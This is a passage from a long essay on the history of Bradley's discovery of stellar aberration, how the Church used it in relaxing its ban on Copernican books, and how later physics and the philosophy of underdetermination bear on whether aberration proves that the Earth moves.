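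Tabarroni's *Manfredi, Eustachio* treats Manfredi's refusal as sincere. In his view, Manfredi thought that nobody had tested Bradley's explanation enough, and believed all his life that the Earth stands still. Manfredi's university lectures, which his successor published in 1749, give this some support. He taught that only pure geometry offers perfect certainty, and that astronomers should know the effects well before theorising about causes. He warned that physical theories could lead astronomers astray, citing Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of matter supposed to carry the planets round.

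But the lectures also count against Tabarroni's view. Manfredi told his students that Newton's system, in which the Earth moves, agreed wonderfully with the facts and was the only one with any chance of being correct. His caution about causes did not commit him to a stationary Earth. Bradley had shown the same caution at Wanstead when he put off looking for a cause.

Gualandi and Bònoli think that Manfredi's caution was partly imposed and partly natural, and that each reinforced the other. This could plausibly explain his silence about causes, but not the contorted argument at the end. Merely suspending judgement would have given him no reason to argue against the Earth's motion, but needing a censor's approval would.

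### A correction that anyone could use

Astronomers could use Bradley's rule without agreeing on what caused aberration. Without the rule, a measured star position could be wrong by up to 20.5″, far more than the error of the best instruments. Astronomers soon began to correct their observations for aberration routinely.

The French expedition to Lapland in 1736 and 1737, led by Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, was an early case of observers correcting their results for aberration. The expedition measured the length of a degree of latitude to find out whether the Earth is flattened at the poles. The party used a zenith sector by Graham to observe the same stars from both ends of a line, some weeks apart. Aberration can move a star by nearly 10″ in a month. An arcsecond of latitude is about 31 metres on the ground, so a 10″ error would have put the measurement off by about 300 metres.

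### What the Church did with it

Finocchiaro, in *Retrying Galileo, 1633–1992*, prints the internal documents in which Church officials argued for relaxing the ban on Copernican books. They show that aberration played a part in 1757 and a larger one in 1820.

Bradley's discovery seems to have played no part in the Church's decision to permit a reprint of Galileo's *Dialogue*, which a press in Padua published in 1744. The editor had first changed marginal notes to call the Earth's motion hypothetical. The official who recommended approval relied on the difference between teaching the Copernican system as fact and using it as a hypothesis, and he mentioned no new astronomical evidence.

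In 1757 the Congregation of the Index, the office that kept the list of forbidden books, was preparing a new edition. It asked Pietro Lazzari, a Jesuit professor of church history in Rome, whether to keep the general ban on books teaching the Earth's motion. Lazzari recommended dropping it. He thought the astronomical demonstrations did not belong in a short memorandum, so he mostly cited respected people who accepted them. He also cited Bradley's letter to Halley.

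He also named aberration among the phenomena that a moving Earth explains simply, along with nutation, the tides and the motions of the Moon and comets. He did not treat any one of them as decisive. He compared the evidence to a marble altar he had seen workers take apart in Rome for shipment to Lisbon. If someone later fits the many unequal pieces together perfectly, he reasoned, nobody doubts that each is back in its original place.

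Lazzari described these phenomena as consequences that astronomers had worked out first and then confirmed by observation. That was wrong for aberration, which Bradley observed before he explained it.

Much of Lazzari's case was practical. Italian bookshops openly sold books that taught the Earth's motion, and Protestants used the ban to make Rome look ignorant. The Congregation accepted his advice in April 1757, with the approval of Pope Benedict XIV. The 1758 Index left out the general ban but still listed five Copernican books by name, including the *Dialogue*.

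The question came up again in 1820, when Rome's chief censor, Anfossi, refused to license an astronomy textbook by Giuseppe Settele, a professor at the city's university, because it taught the Earth's motion as fact. The Inquisition overruled him in August, but he continued to complain that his opponents rejected what the Holy Spirit had stated many times and believed "what their stellar parallax and aberration tell them". He added that the best astronomers disagreed about these discoveries.

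Maurizio Olivieri, the Inquisition's commissary general, answered Anfossi that autumn. He conceded that astronomers did not all agree about parallax, which was fair because Bessel would not measure it for another eighteen years. But he wrote that they had verified aberration for about a century and all regarded it as "a true physical demonstration of the earth's annual motion". When Anfossi cited the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi, who had seen no such demonstration, Olivieri replied that Gassendi had died long before anyone discovered aberration or nutation.

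Olivieri's main argument was that the Church had condemned the doctrine of Copernicus and Galileo in 1616 because of an absurdity: they could not explain why a moving Earth would not throw the air and sea into chaos. Later science had removed this difficulty, he said, so the Church could now allow the Earth's motion without admitting a mistake. Aberration supported his argument by showing that the modern doctrine was sound, but it could not show what the officials of 1616 had meant.

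In 1822, Anfossi blocked another publication, an extract from Settele's book. That September, the Inquisition ruled that Rome's censor must no longer refuse works that taught the Earth's motion, and Pope Pius VII confirmed the ruling. The 1835 Index finally omitted the five named books.

### Was it the first proof?

Linda Hall Library's *Eustachio Manfredi* (2019) calls aberration "the first evidence that the Earth orbits the Sun", and Gualandi and Bònoli call it the first demonstration, though an unsought one. These descriptions are misleading if they suggest that astronomers were undecided until 1729. Huygens had written more than thirty years earlier, in a passage Lazzari quoted, that all astronomers accepted the Earth's motion except the slow-witted and those who let others decide their beliefs. Huygens was not neutral, but Bradley also expected most of his readers to agree that the Earth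 moves.

Few if any astronomers are known to have given up a stationary Earth because of aberration. Most of Bradley's English readers had given it up already. In Rome, the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich told Lazzari that natural reason made a stationary Earth most improbable, and that only deference to faith could make him believe in it. Anfossi, who rejected the Earth's motion, was no more impressed by aberration in 1820 than by any other astronomical argument.

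Newton's mechanics had given Copernicans strong reasons to believe in the Earth's yearly motion, but before Bradley discovered aberration they had no reliable sign of it in the stars. Afterward, they could point to a shift in every star they measured.

This mattered to people who needed a demonstration they could cite, whatever they privately believed. Lazzari quoted the Jesuit Honoré Fabri's assurance, published in 1665, that the Church would declare the Earth's motion compatible with Scripture as soon as someone demonstrated it.

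Gingerich, in *Truth in Science*, doubts that a single observation could have been enough to convince people that the Earth moves. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading Catholic theologian of Galileo's day, questioned in 1615 whether anyone would find evidence of that motion. Gingerich thinks that even a measured parallax would not have convinced Bellarmine. In *If there were a true demonstration* (2002), he argues that parallax convinces people today because it fits into Newton's physics, and that science advances "more by persuasion than by proof".

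Lazzari's memorandum supports Gingerich's view, because Lazzari was persuaded by the way many pieces of evidence fitted together, and aberration was only one of them.

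## Does aberration prove that the Earth moves?

Olivieri told Anfossi in 1820 that aberration was a physical demonstration of the Earth's yearly motion. It is very strong evidence but not strict proof, because someone could still hold that the Earth is at rest by attributing its motion to the stars and to the light already on its way from them.

### Moving the stars instead

The simplest reply is that the stars really do move as they appear to. In 1729 an opponent could have made this work well by supposing that all the stars lie on one great sphere, whose centre travels round the Earth once a year in a circle with 1/10,000 of the sphere's radius. When the sphere shifts towards some point in the sky, every star appears to shift towards that point by an amount proportional to the sine of its angle from the point, which is Bradley's rule. If the sphere always shifts towards the place where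 the Sun was three months earlier, the stars' shifts also happen at the right times of year.

Bradley's readers could have seen two weaknesses in this explanation. The size of the circle is arbitrary, so it would be a coincidence that the travel time for sunlight Bradley calculated from it roughly agreed with the one found from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. All the stars would also have to be equally far away, to within the two or three per cent that Bradley's measurements allowed, although some look 100 times brighter than others.

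Astronomers now know that the stars' distances differ enormously, so each star would have to move in a circle of a different size, with a radius of about 1/10,000 of its distance from the Earth. Gamma Draconis is nearly 10 million times as far away as the Sun. Its circle would have a radius of about 975 Sun–Earth distances, more than thirty times that of Neptune's orbit, and the star would have to move at about a tenth of the speed of light to complete it in a year. Any star more than about 1,600 light-years away would have to move faster than light. The stars' motions would also have to be timed so that they all appeared in step from the Earth, even though their light had left them in different centuries.

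### Letting the stars follow the Sun

Tycho centred the stars on the Earth, but a better stationary-Earth theory has them all share the Sun's yearly motion. Every star then has the same position relative to the Earth as in the Copernican system, for the same reason that the planets do in Tycho's, so the theory gives every star the right parallax.

If the Sun moves around a stationary Earth, the delay of light accounts for the Sun's aberration. Sunlight takes 499 seconds to reach the Earth, and the Sun, moving at 29.8 kilometres a second, travels about 14,900 kilometres in that time. Seen from the Earth, the Sun therefore appears 20.5″ behind its present place, which is the same displacement that a Copernican attributes to aberration.

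For a star, the same reasoning fails. Gamma Draconis is about 155 light-years away. If it moved in a straight line at 29.8 kilometres a second, it would indeed be 20.5″ from its apparent place by the time its light arrived. But a star that follows the Sun goes round in a circle and is back where it started after a year. Its light shows where it was on that circle 155 years ago, which is never more than one Sun–Earth distance from the centre. From 9.8 million times that distance, the largest possible shift is:

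206,265″ ÷ 9,800,000 = 0.021″

This is the star's parallax, not its aberration. The delay changes only the date on which each shift appears. A star twice as far away would shift half as much, and a star at 155½ light-years would be six months out of step with one at 155. Bradley's eight stars, however, all gave the same circle, and the dates of their shifts followed a single rule.

Even if light picked up the star's velocity as it left, that would not explain aberration on a stationary Earth. Light travelling in a straight line would still arrive from the place where it set out, whatever its speed.

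### What the light would have to do

If the Earth is at rest, starlight must follow a curved path to give every star a shift of 20.5″. Suppose everything in space, including light on its way to the Earth, shares the Sun's yearly circuit. Light from a star at the pole of the ecliptic then follows a corkscrew with a radius of one Sun–Earth distance and makes one turn for each light-year it travels.

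In each turn of the corkscrew, the light travels one light-year forwards, or 63,241 Sun–Earth distances, and 2π, or 6.283, of the same units sideways. Dividing the sideways distance by the forward distance gives an angle of 0.0000994 radians, or 20.5″. This angle is the same all along the corkscrew, so the star's distance makes no difference. The shift also comes on the right dates.

This version fits everything Bradley observed, but it requires light halfway between Gamma Draconis and the Earth to keep changing direction in step with the Sun, although that light is more than 75 light-years from the Sun, the star and the Earth. Light from every other star and galaxy would have to do the same. Only the Earth and the things that travel with it, such as the Moon, would be exempt. Physicists know of no force that acts this way. The theory also predicts nothing new, because it is the Copernican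 theory with the Earth's orbital motion subtracted from everything else. General relativity allows astronomers to use coordinates in which the Earth is at rest, but those coordinates only describe the shared motion of the stars and their light, without separately explaining it.

The only reason to believe in corkscrew light is a wish to keep the Earth still. Copernicans had also relied on an extra assumption, that the stars were too distant for the instruments of the time to detect their parallax. But astronomers could test that assumption, and Bessel eventually confirmed it by measuring a star's parallax.

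*From Drag to Invariance* (2025) describes aberration as a new argument for the Earth's orbital motion, independent of parallax. A stationary-Earth theory can reproduce parallax by having the stars move. To reproduce aberration for stars at different distances, it would have to make them move at absurd speeds or bend their light.

### Why a star's own motion does not matter

A more modern objection is based on the principle that motion is relative. If a star looks shifted to a moving observer, a moving star should also look shifted to an observer at rest. Aberration should then depend on the star's motion as much as on the Earth's, so it could not show which of them moves.

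Binary stars, pairs of stars that circle each other, are a good test of whether a star's own motion causes aberration. The two stars of Beta Aurigae each move at about 110 kilometres a second in a four-day orbit seen almost edge-on. If these speeds caused aberration, the stars would appear shifted in opposite directions by up to 76″ each, putting them as much as two and a half arcminutes apart. Anyone with binoculars could watch them separate and close up again every two days. In fact they are about three thousandths of an arcsecond apart and look like a single star through any ordinary telescope.

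This puzzled physicists for some time after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. According to a document in the Einstein Papers (1921), one of them had a note on the problem ready to appear in the *Astrophysical Journal* but withdrew it on 28 July 1921 after finding the answer. In the replacement, the physicist called the difficulty only apparent, "though a good paradox". The physicist had followed the light waves that each star sends out along its orbit. Because light travels at the same speed however its source is moving, the stars' orbital speeds did not affect where they appeared.

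Once light has left a star, its path does not depend on the star's motion. Light from two stars in a close pair starts from nearly the same place and reaches the Earth in nearly the same direction. A telescope must be tilted by the same amount to observe either star, because the tilt depends on how the telescope moves while the light is inside it.

The principle of relativity still holds, because there are two different comparisons to make. Suppose one observer travels along with a star and another passes by at speed V. If the first sees the star at an angle θ to the line of motion and the second at θ′, relativity gives:

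tan(θ′/2) = tan(θ/2) × √((c − V)/(c + V))

Here V is the speed of the observer relative to the star, and it makes no difference which of them moves. Astronomers have no observer travelling with the star, so they compare the star's direction on two dates, when the Earth has different velocities. Kassner (2001), in *Why the Bradley aberration cannot be used to measure absolute speeds*, works out this comparison by applying the formula to two observers who meet at one place and look at the same star. The star's speed cancels out, leaving only the observers' relative speed.

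Kassner was answering G. Sardin's proposal for a speedometer that would measure absolute speed from the aberration of light from an onboard lamp. The lamp would change speed whenever the observer did, so the angle of its light would never change and the device would always read zero.

Kassner also gives a formula for a source that changes speed between the two measurements, in which the source's speeds do not cancel. This formula does not apply to binary stars, whose velocities change all the time, because it assumes that the light always leaves at the same angle to the source. A star shines in all directions, so when its velocity changes, light that left it at a different angle reaches the Earth, and the two changes cancel. MathPages' *Did Einstein Misunderstand Aberration?* notes that the aberration formula converts angles between two frames of reference, and the star need not be at rest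 in either.

The Hubble Space Telescope provides a direct check that aberration depends on the observer's velocity. It circles the Earth at about 7.5 kilometres a second, which adds a shift of up to 5″ to the stars it observes. This extra shift reverses every three quarters of an hour, and astronomers on the ground do not see it in the same stars. Even someone who believes in a stationary Earth accepts that the satellite moves. The same rule that gives a shift of 5″ from the satellite's known speed gives a speed of 29.8 kilometres a second for the Earth from the yearly shift of 20.5″.

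Aberration shows that the Earth's velocity changes during the year, by about 60 kilometres a second between March and September. It can't give the Earth's absolute speed, because adding the same velocity to the March and September values wouldn't alter the difference between them.

### A telescope full of water

Bradley had explained aberration by treating light as particles, but by the middle of the nineteenth century most physicists thought light was a wave in the ether, an invisible medium that filled all of space. If his explanation had depended on particles, they might have rejected his conclusion that the Earth moves.

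In the 1760s Roger Boscovich, the Jesuit mathematician who advised Lazzari, suggested a test using a telescope filled with water. Light travels through water at about three quarters of its speed in air, so the Earth carries the telescope further while the light is inside it, and the telescope should have to tilt more.

In a tube one metre long, the Earth's motion carries the eyepiece sideways by 0.099 mm while light travels down through air, and by 0.133 mm while it travels down through water. If the tube leans by the usual 20.5″, light from a star overhead meets the water's surface at 20.5″ to the tube's axis, and refraction reduces this angle to 15.4″. The light then heads for a point 0.075 mm ahead of the eyepiece. By the time it arrives, the eyepiece has moved 0.133 mm, which is 0.058 mm too far.

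The observer would have to tilt the telescope further to catch the light. The total angle would be 20.5″ multiplied by n², where n is the refractive index, the factor by which a material slows light. For water, n is about 4/3, which gives 36.4″. Anyone using a telescope as good as Bradley's would have noticed the 16″ difference.

François Arago tried a related experiment in Paris in 1810. He put a glass prism in front of a telescope and measured how much it bent the light of different stars. The Earth was moving towards some of them and away from others, so their light should have met the glass at different speeds and bent by different amounts. Arago found no difference. He believed at the time that light was made of particles, and could only suggest that stars send them out at many speeds and that the eye detects only those within a narrow range of speeds.

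In 1871 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, filled a telescope with water. He observed Gamma Draconis through it in spring and autumn, and the star shifted by the same amount as it did in a telescope filled with air.

### Ether that moves with the water

By then physicists had an explanation. Arago had asked Augustin Fresnel, who was developing the wave theory of light, whether waves could account for the prism result. Fresnel answered in 1818 that a moving transparent material partly drags light along with it. If the material has refractive index n and moves at speed v, the light gains a speed of v × (1 − 1/n²). In water, where n is about 4/3, the light gains about 7/16 of the water's speed.

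In the one-metre telescope, the water moves 0.133 mm sideways while the light passes through it. In Fresnel's theory, the water carries the light seven sixteenths of that distance, or 0.058 mm, which is exactly how far the eyepiece would otherwise overshoot the light. The light therefore reaches the eyepiece with the telescope at its usual tilt of 20.5″, and Fresnel predicted that filling a telescope with water would not change this angle. Hippolyte Fizeau tested the dragging in 1851 by sending light with and against water flowing through tubes. The flow changed the light's speed by about as much as Fresnel's formula predicted.

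Fresnel supposed that ether is denser inside transparent materials, and that a moving material carries along only its extra ether. This part of the theory was weak because the same water would have to drag a different amount of ether for each colour of light. Water slows blue light slightly more than red, so its refractive index, n, depends on the colour.

In 1845, George Stokes proposed instead that the Earth carries all the nearby ether with it, while the ether far away stays at rest. The ether inside a telescope would then move with the telescope, so it would not matter whether the tube contained air or water. Aberration would happen higher up, where light crosses from the still ether into the moving ether. There the flow would carry one side of each wave slightly ahead of the other, tilting the wave. Stokes showed that the total tilt would be v/c, as Bradley's rule requires, if the ether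 flows without swirling.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz found the flaw in Stokes's theory in 1886. Stokes needed the ether to be still at ground level and to flow without swirling above it. But if the ether can't be compressed and flows without swirling, it can't also stick to the surface of a moving globe. It would slip past the ground, in some places at one and a half times the Earth's speed.

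The next year Albert Michelson and Edward Morley made the choice between the two theories harder. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles and recombined them to form a pattern of light and dark fringes. As *A Review on the Properties and Nature of Light* explains, they looked for a shift in this pattern. If the Earth moves through the ether, turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by about 0.4 of a fringe, but they found less than a twentieth of that. The result suggested that the ether near the ground moves with the Earth, as Stokes had proposed. But aberration was easiest to explain if the Earth moves freely through the ether, as in Fresnel's theory.

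### What relativity changed

Einstein removed the conflict in 1905 by doing without the ether. In special relativity, light in empty space has the same speed for every observer, and velocities combine by a new rule. If water moves at speed v and light travels through it at c/n, an observer who sees the water go by measures the light's speed as:

(c/n + v) ÷ (1 + v/(nc))

When v is small compared with c, this is almost exactly c/n + v(1 − 1/n²). Fresnel's fraction therefore comes from the way velocities combine, and the problem with colours disappears because no ether has to move. Airy's result is also easy to understand, because for an observer moving with the telescope, the light comes straight down the tube and meets the water's surface at a right angle. It therefore does not bend, whatever its speed in the water.

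Newton's particle theory of light also predicts Airy's result. Newton thought that particles of light speed up when they enter water, and in the same one-metre tube the effects of the shorter travel time and the refraction cancel. Léon Foucault ruled this out in 1850 by showing that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The table gives the shift that each theory predicts for a star at right angles to the Earth's motion.

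| Theory | Shift through air | Shift through water | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's particles | 20.5″ | 20.5″ | Light is slower in water, not faster |
| Waves in ether that the water does not drag | 20.5″ | 36.4″ | Airy saw no change |
| Fresnel's partly dragged ether | 20.5″ | 20.5″ | Each colour needs a different drag |
| Stokes's fully dragged ether | 20.5″ | 20.5″ | The ether would slip at the ground |
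| Special relativity | 20.5″ | 20.5″ | None known |

The relativistic formula differs slightly from Bradley's. For a star that appears at 45° to the Earth's line of motion, Bradley's rule gives a shift of 14.4925″ and relativity gives 14.4930″. For a star at any apparent angle θ from that line, the difference is close to (v/c)²/4 × sin 2θ. It is greatest at 45° and 135°, where it reaches 0.0005″, about a thousandth of the smallest angle Bradley thought he could measure.

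Physicists replaced the particles of light with waves in an ether, and then gave up the ether. Through each change, Bradley's sine rule remained accurate to within 0.0005″, and the size of the shift still depended on the ratio of the Earth's speed to the speed of light. In each theory, the annual shift also required the Earth's velocity to change over the year. Relativity did remove Bradley's assumption that a star has a single "true place" from which aberration displaces it. In relativity, a star's direction always depends on the observer's motion, and astronomers choose the frame of the Sun and planets as a convenient standard.

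### The Sun's own change of velocity

The Sun's motion around the centre of the Galaxy adds an almost constant aberration, which *Gaia reference frame amid quasar variability and proper motion patterns* (2015) puts at about 2½ arcminutes. But the Sun's path is curved, so its velocity slowly changes direction, and the stars' apparent positions should slowly change too.

The expected rate follows from the acceleration of anything that moves in a circle, v²/r:

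1. The Sun moves at about 230 kilometres a second, at about 26,700 light-years from the centre. This gives an acceleration of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared.
2. Over a year, the Sun's velocity changes by about 6.6 millimetres a second.
3. Dividing by the speed of light gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ radians, or about 4.5 millionths of an arcsecond a year.

At that rate a star's apparent position takes more than 200,000 years to change by one arcsecond. Astronomers measure this change using quasars, the bright centres of galaxies so distant that their real motion across the sky is too small to see. Nearby stars are unsuitable because their own motions across the sky are far larger than the change. All quasars should appear to drift towards the point that the Sun is accelerating towards, at a rate proportional to the sine of their angle from that point. This is Bradley's rule with the Earth's velocity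 replaced by the yearly change in the Sun's velocity.

Gaia, a satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), measured the positions of stars and quasars from 2014 to 2025. *Gaia Early Data Release 3* (2020) used about 1.2 million of the best-measured quasars and found a drift of 5.05 millionths of an arcsecond a year, with an uncertainty of 0.35. The direction matched that of the Galactic centre to within the error of about five degrees. According to ESA's *Measuring the acceleration of the Solar System with Gaia* (2020), the corresponding acceleration pulls the solar system about 115 kilometres away from a straight path each year.

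During the 34 months of observations, a quasar could have drifted by only about 14 millionths of an arcsecond, less than a millionth of the shift Bradley measured. Gaia cannot detect this drift in a single quasar, but averaging many measurements reduces random errors. If the yearly motion of each quasar were uncertain by 400 millionths of an arcsecond, the average for 1.2 million quasars would be uncertain by less than 0.4 millionths.

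As with Busch's constant, averaging does not remove an error that all the measurements share. *A posteriori correction of Gaia CRF proper motions using conditional probability* (2026) uses parallax to address part of this problem. Quasars are too distant to have a measurable parallax, so any parallax that Gaia's data show for one must be an error. Because errors in parallax and in motion are related, the false parallax helps to correct the motion.

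Another analysis of Gaia's quasars, *Observing the Peculiar Acceleration of our Solar System with Quasar Proper Motions* (2026), found a drift of 5.55 millionths of an arcsecond a year, plus or minus about 0.54. This agrees with the 2020 value, but it comes from the same satellite. A more independent check comes from radio astronomers, who combined almost forty years of quasar observations from telescopes on different continents and found 5.83, with an uncertainty of 0.23. This is higher than Gaia's 2020 value by nearly twice the combined uncertainty. The difference could be due to chance or a small error in one of the methods. Both results are many times larger than their uncertainties, so there is little doubt that the drift is real.

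The Sun's acceleration has not made its absolute speed measurable. Brown, Bastian and Klioner (2025), in *The Gaia Astrometric Catalogue and Secular Aberration Drift in Proper Motions*, discuss a proposal to convert Gaia's catalogue to the view of an observer at rest relative to the Galactic centre. The conversion would require an accurate value for the Sun's velocity, which astronomers have to measure in some other way. Gaia's catalogue therefore keeps the constant 2½ arcminutes of aberration in its positions.

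ESA published Gaia's fourth data release on 2 December 2026. Panyos (2026), in *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*, reports that the release contains half of the observations the satellite made. According to ESA's *Gaia DR4 content*, it covers 66 months, almost twice the period behind the 2020 result. If only random errors mattered, the longer period would cut the uncertainty in the drift to about a third, or 0.12 millionths of an arcsecond a year. That would be small enough to show whether the difference between the Gaia and radio telescope results is real. ESA's *Gaia DR4 papers* lists a study of patterns in quasar motions among those prepared for the release.

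## Why could an unsought effect decide what planned tests had not?

Astronomers had planned to test the Earth's motion by looking for parallax. Failing to find it could not refute the Copernicans, who could always suppose that the stars were farther away. They could not have explained an absence of aberration in the same way, because its size depends on the ratio of the Earth's orbital speed to the speed of light, whatever the star's distance. The eclipses of Jupiter's moons had already given a rough value for that ratio.

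An astronomer in 1700 could therefore have planned a much better test. If sunlight takes 11 minutes to reach the Earth, as Rømer thought, the Earth's motion should make the declination of Gamma Draconis vary by about 52″ over the year. With the later estimate of 7 minutes, the range should be about 33″. Bradley found 39″. If an astronomer with a telescope as good as Graham's had found no shift, Copernicans would have had to give up either the idea that the Earth moves or Rømer's explanation of the eclipses. Astronomers went on looking for parallax instead, and Bradley worked out the prediction only after he had seen the effect.

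### How new assumptions break a tie

If light were instantaneous, there would be no aberration whether the Earth moved or not. Once astronomers added a finite speed of light to both systems, Copernicus's implied that every star would appear to shift during the year, while Tycho's, in which the stars have no yearly motion, implied that none would.

In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, the philosopher John Worrall counts two theories as empirically equivalent only if they share all their observational consequences. The systems of Copernicus and Tycho never met that standard, although they agreed about the planets and nobody before Rømer had reason to think they disagreed about aberration.

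Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a general argument of this kind in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), which Balashov and Rosenberg (2002) reprint in their anthology *Philosophy of Science*. They were attacking the view that every successful theory has rivals that no observation could ever tell apart from it, so that evidence can never justify choosing one theory. Their argument has three premises:

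- What scientists can observe depends on their instruments. Tycho could not have seen a shift of 20″, but Molyneux could.
- A theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions before it predicts anything observable.
- Scientists discard some auxiliary assumptions and adopt new ones, as they did when they accepted that light takes time to travel.

So nobody can draw up a final list of a theory's observable consequences. Two theories may agree on everything scientists can test today, but a new instrument or assumption could later reveal a difference. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes a similar case in the study of gravity, where the classic tests of Einstein's theory could not decide between rival theories but modern tests conceivably can.

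Laudan and Leplin tested their argument on a hard case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Aberration does not break this tie, because it reveals only changes in the Earth's velocity. Laudan and Leplin imagined a new particle, the "bason", that appears only if the universe is moving, and whose numbers would let physicists measure the universe's speed. They admitted that someone could restore the tie by adding that basons appear only above a certain speed. But they thought that nobody could rule out a discovery like the bason in advance, because the expectation of a permanent tie rests on Newton's mechanics, which might itself be wrong.

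### Equal predictions, unequal support

Laudan and Leplin argue in the second half of their paper that even theories with exactly the same observable consequences need not have equal support, because a theory can gain support from evidence it does not predict. Their example is continental drift, which implies both that every region's climate has changed and that old rocks are magnetised in directions that no longer line up with the Earth's magnetic pole. In the 1950s and 1960s geologists found strong evidence of the magnetic change. This supported continental drift, and so the claim about climate, which implies nothing about magnetism.

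A correct prediction may also give a theory no support. Laudan and Leplin imagine a preacher who believes that reading scripture brings on puberty, and who has 1,000 boys read it for nine years from the age of seven. All of them reach puberty by sixteen, as the theory predicts, but they would have done so without the reading.

The continental drift example helps to explain why English astronomers already accepted a moving Earth in 1725. The orbits of Jupiter's moons are the same in Tycho's system as in Copernicus's, and they fit Newton's law of gravity. They therefore supported Newton's mechanics, which implies that the Earth moves round the Sun. Tycho's system matched the planetary positions as well as Copernicus's did, but it had no comparable theory behind it. Aberration therefore added to a case for a moving Earth that was already strong.

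### Could the tie come back?

A common reply to Laudan and Leplin, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a theory could have an equivalent rival at every moment, even if it is not always the same one. The dispute over the Earth's motion fits this reply. Tycho's original system could not account for aberration, but someone can still treat the Earth as at rest by supposing that all starlight follows a corkscrew path.

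The corkscrew theory is a much weaker rival than Tycho's system was. Tycho's system had its own account of the heavens, and the lack of visible parallax counted in its favour. The corkscrew theory takes the size and timing of every shift from the Copernican theory and explains nothing further. Laudan and Leplin call such a copy "totally parasitic" on the theory it imitates, and do not count it as a genuine rival. Tulodziecki, discussing conspiracy theories, similarly argues that anyone can make a theory fit the evidence with enough effort, but that this alone does not make it a serious competitor.

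Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept most of Laudan and Leplin's reasoning but think it proves less than they claimed. They think it shows that science has tools that may eventually break a tie between theories, but doesn't guarantee that they will. This seems right for the Earth's motion. If light were instantaneous, there would have been no aberration to find, and astronomers would have had no yearly shift as evidence until Bessel measured a parallax in 1838.

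*Equivalencia empírica y subdeterminación en las teorías físicas* argues that scientists cannot know that two theories will agree on all future evidence, and so should treat every tie between them as temporary. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to build a better telescope, but it gives no estimate of how long a tie will last.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks temporary ties between theories are worrying enough. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he dismisses most of the permanent ties philosophers have constructed, because the general recipes for them only repeat old sceptical puzzles. Any theory, for instance, can be tied with the hypothesis that Descartes's demon deceives people about everything they see. Stanford worries instead about serious theories that nobody has thought of yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that scientists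 have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew when the same evidence supported a later theory just as well. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, for example, also supported Descartes's and Newton's. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, though he admits that history gives only fallible evidence for this.

At the end of 1726, Bradley and Molyneux had considered instrumental error, nutation and a distorted atmosphere, but not the correct explanation. Choosing the best of the three would have led them to a false conclusion, however carefully they compared them.

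Stanford's argument casts more doubt on some of Bradley's conclusions than on others. Bradley thought of light as particles, but physicists later preferred waves in an ether, which Huygens had already proposed in the seventeenth century. They then replaced the ether with relativity, which nobody had thought of in 1729. Under all three theories, the yearly shift in the stars' positions required the Earth's velocity to change. An unknown theory of light could replace today's without bringing back a stationary Earth.

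### Where Duhem's objection applies

The French physicist Pierre Duhem denied that crucial experiments are possible, for two reasons. One, which the missing parallax illustrates, is that a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong.

Duhem's main example was Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light in water, which most physicists took to refute the idea that light is made of particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem replied that it refuted Newton's system only as a whole, including his assumptions about how water acts on the particles. He thought that physicists could have built a different particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to.

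The same objection applies to aberration. Someone who believed the Earth was stationary would expect Gamma Draconis not to shift only if they also assumed that the stars have no yearly motion of their own, that their light travels in straight lines, and that the plumb line hangs true. When the star shifted, they could give up any of these assumptions and still believe the Earth was stationary.

Scientists often save a theory by changing an assumption, and sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. In both cases, astronomers could check the assumption separately from the orbit it was meant to explain by looking for the planet.

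Bradley's explanation assumed that light takes time to travel, and the eclipses of Jupiter's moons provided a check on that assumption. Rømer's reasoning about the eclipses works equally well if the Earth stands still, so it did not assume the motion Bradley wanted to show. Bradley conceded that opponents could deny the finite speed of light, but they would then have needed one cause for the late eclipses and another for the shifting stars. They would also have had to explain why both effects implied roughly the same travel time for light from the Sun to the Earth.

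Sarkar (2000), in *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination*, an article with the same title as Laudan and Leplin's, doubts that independent checks solve the problem in general. He objects that Leplin wants to use only auxiliary assumptions that fit already confirmed theories. Rømer's result also rested on assumptions, such as that Jupiter's moon keeps regular time, and Cassini disputed the result. So the eclipses answer Duhem's objection only in part. They made it hard to deny that light takes time to travel, but they gave no information about whether the stars move or whether starlight travels in straight lines.

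Duhem's other objection was that refuting one hypothesis does not prove its rival, because the truth may be something nobody has considered. If one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but he argued that light might be neither particles nor waves in a medium. His warning was a good one about light, and it also applies to the choice between Tycho and Copernicus, since the Sun turned out not to be at rest either. But aberration bears on a narrower question, whether the Earth's velocity changes during the year, which has only two possible answers.

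### An illustration with numbers

Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability for updating beliefs, makes it easier to compare the two kinds of evidence. One form of it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the Earth moves ÷ chance if it stands still)

A reader undecided about whether the Earth moves might start with odds of 1 to 1 (the figures here are illustrative, not historical estimates). If the Earth stands still, astronomers should find no parallax. If it moves, they will find none only if the stars are too distant for their instruments, which this reader thinks 90 per cent likely. Finding no parallax changes the odds of a moving Earth to 0.9 to 1, so belief in it falls from 50 to 47 per cent. A second failure with an equally good telescope changes almost nothing, because stars too distant for the first would also be too distant for the second.

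Tycho thought it absurd that the stars could be so far away. If he had started undecided about whether the Earth moved and given such distances a 10 per cent chance, the same failure to find parallax would have lowered his belief in a moving Earth to 9 per cent. The two readers agree about the logic and the observations but disagree about how far away the stars might be, which nobody could then measure.

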